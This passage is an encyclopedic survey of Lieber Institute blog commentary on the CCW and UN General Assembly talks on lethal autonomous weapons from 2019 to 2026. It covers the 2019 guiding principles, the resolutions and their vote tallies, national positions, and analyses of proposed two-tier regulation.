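# Lieber Institute commentary on the UN talks about autonomous weapons, 2019–2026

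## The institute, the weapons convention and the 2019 guiding principles

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States disagree on the exact definition, and they have argued for more than a decade about whether such weapons need new law. Most of the debate has taken place in Geneva, where government experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Since 2023, the United Nations General Assembly in New York has also passed resolutions on the subject. Military lawyers, academics and other writers have followed both sets of talks in Articles of War, the blog of the Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare at the United States Military Academy at West Point.

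### The Lieber Institute and its blog

The Lieber Institute was founded in 2016 and is named after Francis Lieber, the Prussian-born professor who wrote most of the code of conduct that Abraham Lincoln issued to Union soldiers in 1863. It researches and teaches the law of armed conflict, which diplomats and the Red Cross usually call international humanitarian law (IHL). Articles of War opened on August 5, 2020, almost nine months after states endorsed their guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), so all of its commentary on those principles is retrospective.

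Articles of War's *Submissions* invites pieces of roughly 800 to 2,000 words from military, academic, policy and humanitarian writers. Staff review the submissions, joined by outside specialists for some articles. A disclaimer on the same page states that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the position of the academy, the Army or the Department of Defense. The editors add that they do not screen articles to fit an agenda or endorse what they publish, but they reserve the right to reject work outside the blog's "editorial line". Articles of War's *Dr Gerald Mako* lists Mako, who has written at least ten posts on autonomous weapons, as a guest author and states that authorship does not indicate affiliation with the blog, the institute or the academy.

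The editors of Articles of War nonetheless favor military operational perspectives. In one of the blog's first posts, *Francis Lieber's Living Legacy* (2020), the Army's top lawyer, Lieutenant General Charles Pede, and Colonel Joshua Berry warned that the volume of commentary could blur the line between what the law is and what some people want it to be. Much of the dispute over LAWS concerns that distinction. Opponents of a treaty hold that existing law already covers these weapons, while supporters answer that it leaves too much open.

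The institute is also writing its own manual on how international law applies to AI in warfare. According to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, the law professors Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the work, drafting began in January 2025, and the project will run into 2027. Watts described the method at a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, summarized in the *AI Manual Workshop Event Report* (2026) by the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore (NUS CIL). The drafters began with LAWS and later widened the scope to other military AI, such as software that helps commanders make decisions. They want to clarify existing law and record the range of reasonable legal views, not to make new law.

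### The law, applied to one drone

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, whether or not it uses AI. Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle above a road for two hours. Its software holds a "target profile", here the shape and heat signature of one type of armored vehicle, and when the sensors register a match, the drone dives and explodes. The ICRC would count this drone as an autonomous weapon because the commander chose the road, the hours and the profile, but nobody chose the specific vehicle. Some loitering munitions already work this way, and mines do too, in a cruder form.

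The rule of distinction obliges an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A heat signature is a poor guide to whether a target qualifies. A tractor with a hot engine might match the profile, and an armored vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender would match it too. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander has to make that comparison at launch, before anyone knows whether the drone will find its vehicle on an empty road or next to a school bus. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. For the drone, that could mean a shorter flight or a radio link through which an operator can cancel the dive.

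The ICRC holds that people must make these judgments, even where machines carry out technical tasks. The judgments are mostly easier to make with the autonomous weapons now in service than with the drone, because armed forces generally use those weapons against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human supervisor can nearly always intervene.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer might find that a drone confuses tractors with targets and approve it only for open desert. But each state conducts its own review, and these reviews produce no common standard. According to NUS CIL's record of the Singapore workshop, Anviksha Pachori raised the further problem that software that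 learns keeps changing after lawyers have approved it.

The negotiators also use two terms that are not settled law. "Meaningful human control" is a proposed standard for how much human judgment the use of force requires. One contributor to Articles of War's *Emerging Technologies* described its aim as "substantial human involvement" in overseeing and directing a system. Governments could still disagree about the drone. One might think the commander exercised control by choosing the road and the hours, while another might want an operator to approve every dive. The "two-tier approach" would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Such a treaty might outlaw a drone that targets people by body heat but allow the one that targets vehicles, within limits on area and duration. The ICRC recommends an instrument of this general kind.

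### A framework treaty that works by consensus

The CCW contains only general provisions. Its bans and restrictions are in five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Commentators later drew lessons about LAWS from the record of those protocols. States join each protocol separately. In March 2025, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties to the convention but only 99 to the protocol on explosive remnants. Any party may propose a new protocol, so a treaty on LAWS could become the sixth. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it.

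The obstacle is that the parties decide by consensus, which allows a single country to block a proposal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). A single country can also block procedural decisions. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if the other parties restricted the role of observers, so the whole session was held informally.

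The political scientist Rosert (2021) argued in *Majorities, Not Consensus* that consensus is closer to a habit than a rule. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) does not contain the word "consensus" and only refers decisions to Article 8 of the convention. Under Article 8, states must adopt new protocols in the same way they adopted the convention, which they did without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that such a non-decision binds nobody. Rosert therefore proposed that the parties switch to a two-thirds majority.

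The legal point looks sound, but it leaves less room for avoiding consensus than it suggests. Rosert relied on Rule 18, under which a majority of the participating states makes a quorum, but a quorum doesn't determine how many states must agree. Practice also weighs heavily against voting. A United Nations record from the 2001 Review Conference contains a proposed statement for its president saying that the parties had never taken a decision by vote. The 2018 mandate of the expert group on LAWS, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), explicitly required the group to work and to adopt its report by consensus.

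### From expert meetings to a set of principles

The parties first put LAWS on their program in 2013. Informal meetings of experts followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the timeline in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. These meetings produced chairs' reports but no commitments. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting that the parties hold every five years, replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties and chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) scheduled two sessions for 2017, the first in April if funding was available by March 1 and otherwise in August. The group missed both dates and first met on November 13–17, 2017, for five days instead of the planned ten.

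In 2018 the group of governmental experts agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". In August 2019, chaired by Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on how humans and machines interact. The parties' annual meeting endorsed all eleven that November and annexed them to its report (United Nations, 2019).

### The eleven principles

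States affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and wrote most of them in very general terms. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit named after the review rule, wrote the fullest contemporary critique, *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019).

Two of the eleven guiding principles concern IHL in general. Principle (a) is that IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. Moyes pointed out that no state had argued otherwise, and the drafters left out human rights law, which governs force outside armed conflict. Principle (h) is that states should consider how the new technology might help to uphold IHL. It reflects an American argument that more accurate weapons kill fewer civilians. Moyes replied that a commander can always comply with the law by not attacking.

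Principles (b) and (c) concern human responsibility. People must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and human–machine interaction should ensure that any use complies with the law. Principle (d) adds that states must ensure accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. Article 36's best objection is probably the one it raised about accountability. If an army authorizes a system with too much freedom of action, it can hold the drone's commander accountable on paper for a strike he had no reasonable means of foreseeing, and the principles do not address that case.

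Principle (e) repeats the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, but only "in accordance with States' obligations". The United States, for example, has never ratified the protocol. Principle (f) covers the security risks of hacking, data spoofing, acquisition by terrorist groups and proliferation. Principle (g) calls for risk assessments and mitigation measures in the design, testing and deployment of emerging technologies in any weapon.

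The last three principles limit the talks themselves. Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were a person (i) or hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology (j), and the CCW offers "an appropriate framework" for the issue (k). Moyes noticed that the drafters wrote "framework" rather than "forum".

### Definition, prohibition and control

The principles do not define the weapons they cover. In 2018, some delegations had called a working definition essential, while others did not want to wait for one. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of a yearbook by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, recount that states agreed in 2019 to center the discussion on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets. That August, Russia insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of LAWS. India proposed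 the capacity to learn or to redefine a mission as a criterion. The choice of criterion matters because the drone above the road, with its fixed profile, is an autonomous weapon for the ICRC but might well not be one under India's proposal.

The principles also do not prohibit anything. The options discussed in 2018 and 2019 were a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States favoured the last option. In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, Acheson (2019) counted 29 states that supported a ban. France and Germany, which had wanted a political declaration, presented the eleven principles as one through a diplomatic grouping, the Alliance for Multilateralism, without changing the text.

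States disagreed most sharply over the degree of human control. Most used the phrase "human control", which had appeared in the group's earlier reports. The United States preferred "human judgment", the wording of its own military directive, and Australia objected that "control" could mean contradictory things. The 2019 report no longer used "human control" as a stand-alone term. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute this to American insistence; Acheson, who was writing for an organisation that campaigns for a ban, names France, Russia and the United Kingdom as objectors too. The report retained principle (c), under which states should consider "a range of factors" in deciding how much human involvement a weapon needs. The principle sets no minimum, so a government that lets a drone search for targets and attack on its own for two hours and one that requires human approval for each attack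 can both say they follow it.

The Arms Control Association reported that the November 2019 meeting could not agree to start formal work on a legal instrument. Over Russia's objection, the meeting gave the group a mandate to work on the "development" of a normative framework, and not just its consideration. Almost every state wanted thirty days of meetings over the next two years. Russia alone insisted on twenty, citing the convention's poor finances, and the parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, was already proposing to take the matter to the General Assembly. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin wrote that this would need a state willing to lead and pay for it, and that none of the militarily advanced countries that wanted progress had shown a clear interest.

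## 2021 to 2025: deadlock in Geneva and votes in New York

The expert group was due to bring recommendations on LAWS to the convention's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but its members could not agree on any. Some lawyers writing about the talks around that time thought a treaty was premature or unattainable, while campaigners for a treaty concluded that states should negotiate one elsewhere. From 2023, a large majority of states also took up the subject in New York while continuing the talks in Geneva.

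### Two sceptical posts

Hitoshi Nasu published *LAWS Debate at the United Nations* in Articles of War on September 23, 2021, while the group was still meeting. Articles of War had announced that he was joining West Point, where he is a professor of law, and the Lieber Institute. He thought diplomats were wasting their time on definitions, accountability and human control, where they could agree only in broad terms. He wanted them to turn the existing law into technical requirements in three areas.

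One was accuracy. The law on identifying targets has traditionally depended on what the attacker believed. A machine has no beliefs and produces only a probability that an object matches its target profile, so Nasu argued that lawyers need an objective, measurable standard. Nobody had agreed on how reliable a system must be. Canada seemed to want a "high degree" of reliability. Finland warned that holding autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than other weapons could encourage armies to keep older, less precise ones.

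His discussion of surrender is the most original part of the post. If engineers programmed a weapon to spare anyone who drops a rifle, fighters could drop their rifles, wait for the weapon to leave and pick them up again. This generally would not violate the ban on perfidy, which covers fake surrenders only when someone is killed, injured or in some cases captured as a result. Nasu suggested that states agree on a surrender procedure that machines could recognize. He also proposed safeguards that make a weapon destroy itself, disarm or steer away when the target turns out to be protected. The CCW's amended mines protocol already requires self-destruct mechanisms in many anti-personnel mines.

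Nasu concluded that it would be "premature (and unnecessary)" to discuss a new binding instrument until researchers had worked out these standards. This doesn't quite follow, because the mines protocol is itself a binding instrument, and states settled its technical rules by negotiating them. Three weeks earlier, Richard Moyes of Article 36 had read the talks very differently. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, Moyes (2021) wrote that the basic approach was now clear and would combine prohibitions and regulations across a broad concept of autonomous weapons. Nasu's narrower forecast, that arguing over concepts would not end the stalemate, held up better. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found the group still divided four years later over what LAWS are and how to ensure human control.

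Brian L. Cox published *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* in Articles of War after the Review Conference had failed. The article probably dates from January 2022, because Cox refers to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, dated December 1, 2021, as published "last month". Cox was a doctoral candidate and lecturer at Cornell Law School and a retired Army lawyer. His biography on the blog lists no position at West Point.

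Cox objected mainly to the definitions in use. The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch both classify weapons by how much a human is involved, but a C-RAM, a defensive system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can be semi-autonomous, human-supervised or autonomous depending on the mode the operator selects. Cox proposed classifying weapons by their purpose, the autonomy they can reach in each mode, what that autonomy contributes and how engineers programmed it. He also argued that a C-RAM doesn't decide anything, because engineers worked out in advance what counts as a threat and the machine carries out their decision. This argument is persuasive for a mortar round in flight, but less so for a drone circling above a road, whose engineers could not know that a school bus would be passing.

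Cox broke with the usual American position on the law by calling the common claim that existing rules are adequate "not entirely accurate". Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expected, not on the harm that followed. So a weapon that kills fewer civilians does not necessarily improve compliance with the law, and a commander whose weapon unexpectedly kills many may not have broken any rule. Cox wrote that states worried about actual deaths will have to rethink accountability. Article 36 had pointed to much the same gap in its critique of the 2019 principles.

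He advised the United States and other countries that invest heavily in their armed forces, including US rivals, to resist any process outside the CCW or parallel to it. He thought such a process might produce a treaty but not international consensus.

### Why some weapons resist regulation

Three members of West Point's law faculty, including department head Shane Reeves, had already made a longer case for pessimism in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy, 2021). They wrote in a personal capacity and expected the lack of a shared definition and the opposition of the major military powers to block a treaty. They then asked whether autonomous weapons were of a kind that states have been willing to regulate.

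They borrowed a theory for that from Watts (2015), *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. Sean Watts, then at Creighton University and now co-lead of the Lieber Institute's manual on AI, had searched the history of weapons law, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms, for traits that made states more or less willing to accept limits. He settled on six: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

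Watts thought effectiveness might matter most, because states have rarely given up a weapon that works. They agreed to ban chemical weapons, which had not proved decisive in the First World War, but have only restricted incendiary weapons, which reach defenders inside fortifications. Reeves and colleagues expected LAWS to be effective because they could react faster than people, operate for long periods and keep working where an enemy has jammed communications. The medical factor also weighed against a ban. States readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because surgeons struggle to find them, but an autonomous weapon that fires ordinary bullets causes ordinary wounds.

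Deployment was harder to judge. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in combat, whereas the armies with the largest investments in landmines and cluster munitions have resisted bans on them. But whether LAWS were already in service in 2021 depended on the definition, and Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys radars, arguably qualified. It was also unclear whether novelty favored restrictions, since states moved early to restrict chemical and biological weapons but not submarines or nuclear arms.

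Reeves and colleagues departed from Watts, their source, on disruptiveness. Watts had noted that powerful states often try to outlaw weapons that threaten their position, as mounted nobles did with the crossbow and Britain with the submarine. Almost all of these attempts failed, so he treated disruptiveness as a strong sign of resistance to regulation. Reeves and colleagues instead stressed that powerful states are willing to outlaw such weapons, and suggested that fear of LAWS in the hands of rogue states or armed groups might help to produce rules on sales and transfers. That is possible, but Watts's history does not support it.

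Only notoriety clearly favored regulation. In an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of LAWS and 22% supported it. Reeves and colleagues also cited an American study by Michael Horowitz, in which support rose when people understood that the weapons would protect US troops.

The overall forecast was that regulation might well fail, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Watts derived the six traits from cases whose outcomes he already knew, and he conceded that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more. He also pointed out that it can be hard to ban a weapon but feasible to limit its use. That distinction matters for LAWS because most governments that want a treaty want the two-tier kind, and many of Watts's examples concern outright bans.

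### The case for leaving Geneva

Human Rights Watch was as pessimistic about the CCW as Cox was, but drew the opposite conclusion. Bonnie Docherty and her colleagues reviewed the meetings since December 2021 in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which Human Rights Watch prepared with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The Review Conference had told the expert group only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In March 2022 Russia's delegates could not travel to Geneva because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused to adopt the agenda. The group lost two of its five days as a result and met informally for the other three. In July Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organizations from commenting on the draft report.

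Human Rights Watch proposed negotiating a treaty the way three earlier ones had been negotiated. Canada started the process that led to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, and Norway started the one that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, each after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. Those negotiations took fourteen and fifteen months, respectively. The General Assembly launched the talks on the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. In all three cases, the participants shared a goal from the start, worked to a deadline and could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. Human Rights Watch told governments that felt bound to the CCW that the 2019 principles call it "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others.

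One objection is that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons would stay away. Human Rights Watch answered that more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions, and two-thirds of the producers and users, had joined the negotiations on those weapons. It also argued that a treaty stigmatizes a weapon even among states that reject it. Many states outside the cluster munitions treaty were indeed phasing out their stocks. But China, Russia and the United States joined neither that treaty nor the mine treaty, and no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks on banning nuclear weapons.

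Cox and Human Rights Watch both expected an independent process to produce a treaty without some of the major powers, but they disagreed about the value of such a treaty. Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons than against cluster bombs. Investigators can identify a cluster bomb from its remains, but the wreck of a drone will often not show whether a person approved the strike.

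### Three resolutions

Austria led the move to New York. A resolution on disarmament goes first to the General Assembly's First Committee, in which all 193 member states sit, and then to the full Assembly, or plenary, for a second vote. Neither vote is binding, because under the UN Charter the Assembly can only recommend disarmament measures to states. A government takes on treaty obligations only by joining the treaty. A majority can, however, convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as 123 states did for the nuclear ban in 2016, but none of the three resolutions on LAWS did so.

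The first was resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), in which states stressed the urgency of the issue and commissioned a report. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the draft asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and invite those of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

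A year later the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Stop Killer Robots reported in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* that the resolution provided for talks in New York in 2025 that were open to every country. The dozens of UN members that have never joined the CCW could therefore take part. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, pointed out that the resolution also mentions the two-tier approach.

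In 2025 the sponsors turned their attention back to Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* summarized their draft, L.41, as calling on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The UN General Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In the resolution, states affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, a point missing from the 2019 principles.

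| Resolution | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Plenary (yes–no–abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 164–5–8 (November 1, 2023) | 152–4–11 (December 22, 2023) |
| 79/62 | 161–3–13 (November 5, 2024) | 166–3–15 (December 2, 2024) |
| 80/57 (draft L.41) | 156–5–8 (November 6, 2025) | 164–6–7 (December 1, 2025) |

The majority was very large in every vote, but the results do not show growing momentum. In the plenary, support rose by 14 between 2023 and 2024, but the number of members that did not vote fell from 26 to nine, so better attendance could account for the whole rise. In the First Committee, where 177 states voted in both years, support fell by three. It fell again in 2025, when eight fewer states voted.

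Some governments changed their positions. North Korea abstained in the 2023 plenary and voted no in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among that year's abstainers. None of the six had abstained or voted no in the 2023 plenary, according to its *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025. In the Government of India's *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), its delegation thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns but repeated that the CCW was the right forum, so its yes vote did not endorse a treaty outside the CCW.

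The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, according to Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023). This vote hardly followed Cox's recommendation to resist parallel processes, but requesting a report committed Washington to very little. In the 2024 plenary vote, the United States neither opposed nor abstained, so it either voted yes again or was one of the nine members that did not vote.

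The United States was probably one of the six states that voted against the resolution in December 2025. The six cannot be identified from the vote totals alone, but the United States opposed two other resolutions on military AI in the same session, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One of these concerned AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, and the United Nations recorded votes against it from the United States, Russia, France, Britain and five other states.

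### Traditionalists, prohibitionists and dualists

The report that states commissioned in 2023 gave commentators many national positions to compare. Benjamin Perrin and Masoud Zamani, who both teach at the University of British Columbia, drew on it in *The Future of Warfare*, published in Articles of War on February 11, 2025. The Lieber Institute lists Perrin as a guest author.

Perrin and Zamani sorted governments into three camps. "Traditionalists", such as Israel, Russia and the United States, consider existing law sufficient. "Prohibitionists", such as Serbia and Kiribati, want a treaty that bans LAWS altogether. "Dualists" want a two-tier treaty. Perrin and Zamani put Austria, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain, Norway, France, Germany, Italy and Luxembourg in this camp.

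The scheme is useful, but the boundaries between its camps are unclear. Perrin and Zamani quote Kiribati's demand to ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. On its own, that wording would not cover a drone that targets only armored vehicles, and Human Rights Watch wants the same kind of ban as one part of a two-tier treaty. The dualists also disagree about which systems to ban. The Netherlands would outlaw systems that can change their own task or rules of engagement without human approval, while France and Germany put more weight on an operator's ability to intervene. Perrin and Zamani found "human approval" no clearer than "human control". The scheme does not place China, which has its own criteria for a ban, or India in any camp.

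The authors expected a treaty to attract wide but not universal support and thought it worth having anyway. They also thought non-binding declarations would be useful in the meantime, as New Zealand had suggested.

### The objection to "meaningful human control"

Six weeks later, in Articles of War's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Zamani returned to the phrase "meaningful human control", on which many of these proposals depend. He traced it to a 2013 policy paper about British unmanned systems, which already used it in two senses. The paper called on Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which is a rule about how to use a weapon. It also used the phrase to mark off the fully autonomous weapons that it said Britain should never develop.

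By 2024, governments that favored the standard had told the Secretary-General that it should require people to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to limit its targets, area and duration, change its mission and switch it off. They also wanted people to be able to exercise judgment "to the extent required by international humanitarian law". Zamani objected that this last element leaves open whether the governments meant existing rules or new ones. If they meant existing rules, the element seems to add nothing.

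Zamani's second objection was that the list treats very different systems alike. A loitering munition may be impossible to recall, but a human launched it, so investigators can establish responsibility fairly easily. Responsibility is harder to establish for software that plans operations in place of a human staff, because several people and programs may contribute to a decision long before anyone fires. He could not tell whether the standard would forbid such software or only require an off switch. He added that remote control can fail in combat, as it repeatedly did with Russia's Uran-9 ground robot in Syria.

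Zamani concluded that human control works better as a principle for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test for soldiers in battle. He is right that the phrase is vague, but armies apply the rule on proportionality even though its term "excessive" is also vague. The Uran-9 example is weaker because it counts against relying on a radio link, and a limit on where and for how long a weapon may search doesn't need one.

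Major Bryan Jack, a legal adviser at an Army command, wanted no new standard. He wrote Articles of War's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* after a symposium in May 2025 at which none of the technical experts would predict how accurate LAWS will be in ten or fifteen years. Jack accepted that the weapons would make mistakes but held that existing law could govern them. As evidence, he said that armies already use such systems, "often without issue", and named Israel's Harpy, Russia's Lancet-3 and the autonomous drones being tested in Ukraine. He did not examine individual strikes, so his list is little evidence of whether those armies obeyed the law. It does suggest that it is largely too late to regulate LAWS before deployment, as states did with blinding lasers.

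Jack also described Human Rights Watch as seeking an outright ban, although by 2022 it was asking for a two-tier treaty. He wrote that calls to ban or curtail LAWS had "not gained traction with the international community". Those calls had not led to binding rules, but 166 states had voted for resolution 79/62 five months before the symposium.

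## Early 2026: lessons from older weapons treaties, and the positions of the major powers

The expert group's mandate ran until the Review Conference of November 2026. In the months before then, Articles of War published several posts on what an instrument on LAWS might contain and which governments would accept it. Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant at the firm Lexbridge Lawyers, looked for guidance in the CCW's protocols. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, examined each major power's position in turn.

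### Nunn's reading of the five protocols

In *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation*, published in Articles of War on February 6, 2026, Nunn argued that international humanitarian law plainly applies to autonomous weapons and that states should stop debating whether it does. She said they should instead set specific limits before armies get used to the weapons, and she thought the CCW's record showed how to do so.

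Protocol I bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, but not ordinary fragmentation weapons. Nunn concluded that states can ban a single design feature if they describe it precisely enough for engineers to test. For autonomous weapons, that feature would be letting a machine select and engage targets without meaningful human control, whatever kind of weapon carries the software.

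Protocol II, which states strengthened in 1996, restricts mines but does not ban them. The full ban on anti-personnel mines, the 1997 Ottawa Convention, was negotiated outside the CCW. For Nunn, this shows that requiring consensus can limit how far regulation goes, and that rules on autonomous weapons may also need a forum outside the CCW. It also shows the harm of delay. Clearing mines has taken decades, and in 2025 several European states announced or pursued plans to leave the Ottawa treaty. She expects autonomous targeting to be even harder to undo, because soldiers can map and clear a minefield, while targeting software spreads through doctrine and supply chains.

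Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, defined as those "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Governments have argued ever since about munitions that burn but have another main purpose, such as smoke shells filled with white phosphorus. Nunn proposes basing rules on what a weapon may do rather than what it is called. The rules would apply when a system selects and engages targets, operates over a wide area or a long period, or attacks on the basis of a general target profile where civilians are likely to be present. They would therefore cover the drone above the road whether its maker called it a munition or an aircraft.

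Nunn's main model is Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers for range-finding and targeting. She would ban systems that select and engage human targets without meaningful human control, restrict their transfer and regulate the rest.

Protocol V obliges states to mark, clear and destroy explosive remnants of war and to cooperate in doing so, but it contains no bans. Nunn suggested that states unable to agree on bans could at least agree to log what an autonomous weapon did and under what settings, build in fail-safes, help investigators and provide remedies for unlawful harm.

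Her argument has two weak points. She blames the words "primarily designed" for the trouble with Protocol III, but the ban she admires in Protocol IV depends on almost the same test, "specifically designed", so something besides the drafting must explain why Protocol IV worked better. Her main proposal also lacks the precision she praises, because nobody has a test for meaningful human control comparable to a laboratory check of whether a fragment shows up on an X-ray.

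### Early bans or easy bans

Nunn mainly argues that regulation works best before a weapon becomes normal. Laura Bruun of SIPRI offered a rival explanation on the ICRC's blog, arguing that the CCW's outright bans mainly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest, such as blinding lasers. Watts had reached a similar conclusion about weapons law in general.

The bans on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers cannot settle the question, because in both cases states acted early and gave up little. An early ban on a weapon that armies valued would be a better test, but none of the five protocols contains one.

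Mines provide some evidence for each side. Most countries eventually gave up anti-personnel mines, which their armies had used for decades, so a weapon's usefulness does not always prevent a ban. But Russia stayed out, and its deputy UN ambassador, Polyanskiy, called these mines a "valid and cost-effective" way to secure the country's borders in *Explanation of vote by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy*. The European withdrawals also fit Bruun's explanation better than Nunn's, because the treaty had not changed but the governments leaving it now saw a greater military threat.

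Russia has treated the other protocols similarly. In a working paper for the convention's annual meeting, the Russian Federation (2024) said that it strictly observed the ban on undetectable fragments and wanted every UN member to join it. It also defended mines other than anti-personnel ones as legitimate and called proposals to revise the incendiary weapons protocol counterproductive.

Military usefulness therefore explains the record better than timing does. Timing may still matter indirectly, since armies come to depend on a weapon once they have trained with it and bought it in bulk. Nunn's proposal is also narrower than a ban on autonomy. Since armed forces mostly aim their autonomous weapons at objects, many could probably accept a ban on systems that hunt people unsupervised, though it is less clear whether the armies fighting in Ukraine could.

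### China's five traits

Mako's series opened on March 9 with *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Articles of War, 2026), about the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when a machine chooses the target. He is inconsistent about command responsibility, the rule that makes commanders liable for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. He first writes that the rule fails for autonomous weapons because commanders do not control them as they control subordinates. Later he recommends it as a way to narrow the accountability gap without a new treaty. The second view is more convincing for a weapon with known defects, because the commander is at fault for deploying it. The rule does not help with the unforeseeable failures that Cox discussed.

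Mako wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons but thought the group "highly unlikely" to produce one by its 2026 deadline, because the major powers would resist. Among those powers, China says it supports a binding instrument, but Mako explained in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Articles of War, March 27, 2026) why this support commits Beijing to so little. China wants negotiations only "when conditions are ripe", and it would ban only weapons that combine five traits.

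The traits come from China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). Suppose the drone above the road picks its own targets from a fixed profile but has a radio link that lets an operator recall it.

| Trait | Meaning in China's paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough payload, and the means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguably not, since an operator can step in |
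| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only what matches its profile |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its profile is fixed |

The recall link alone would exempt the drone from the ban. Without the link, the drone would still be exempt because it cannot learn. Yet it fits the provisional description of a LAWS in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of elements for an instrument, because the drone can select and engage targets without intervention.

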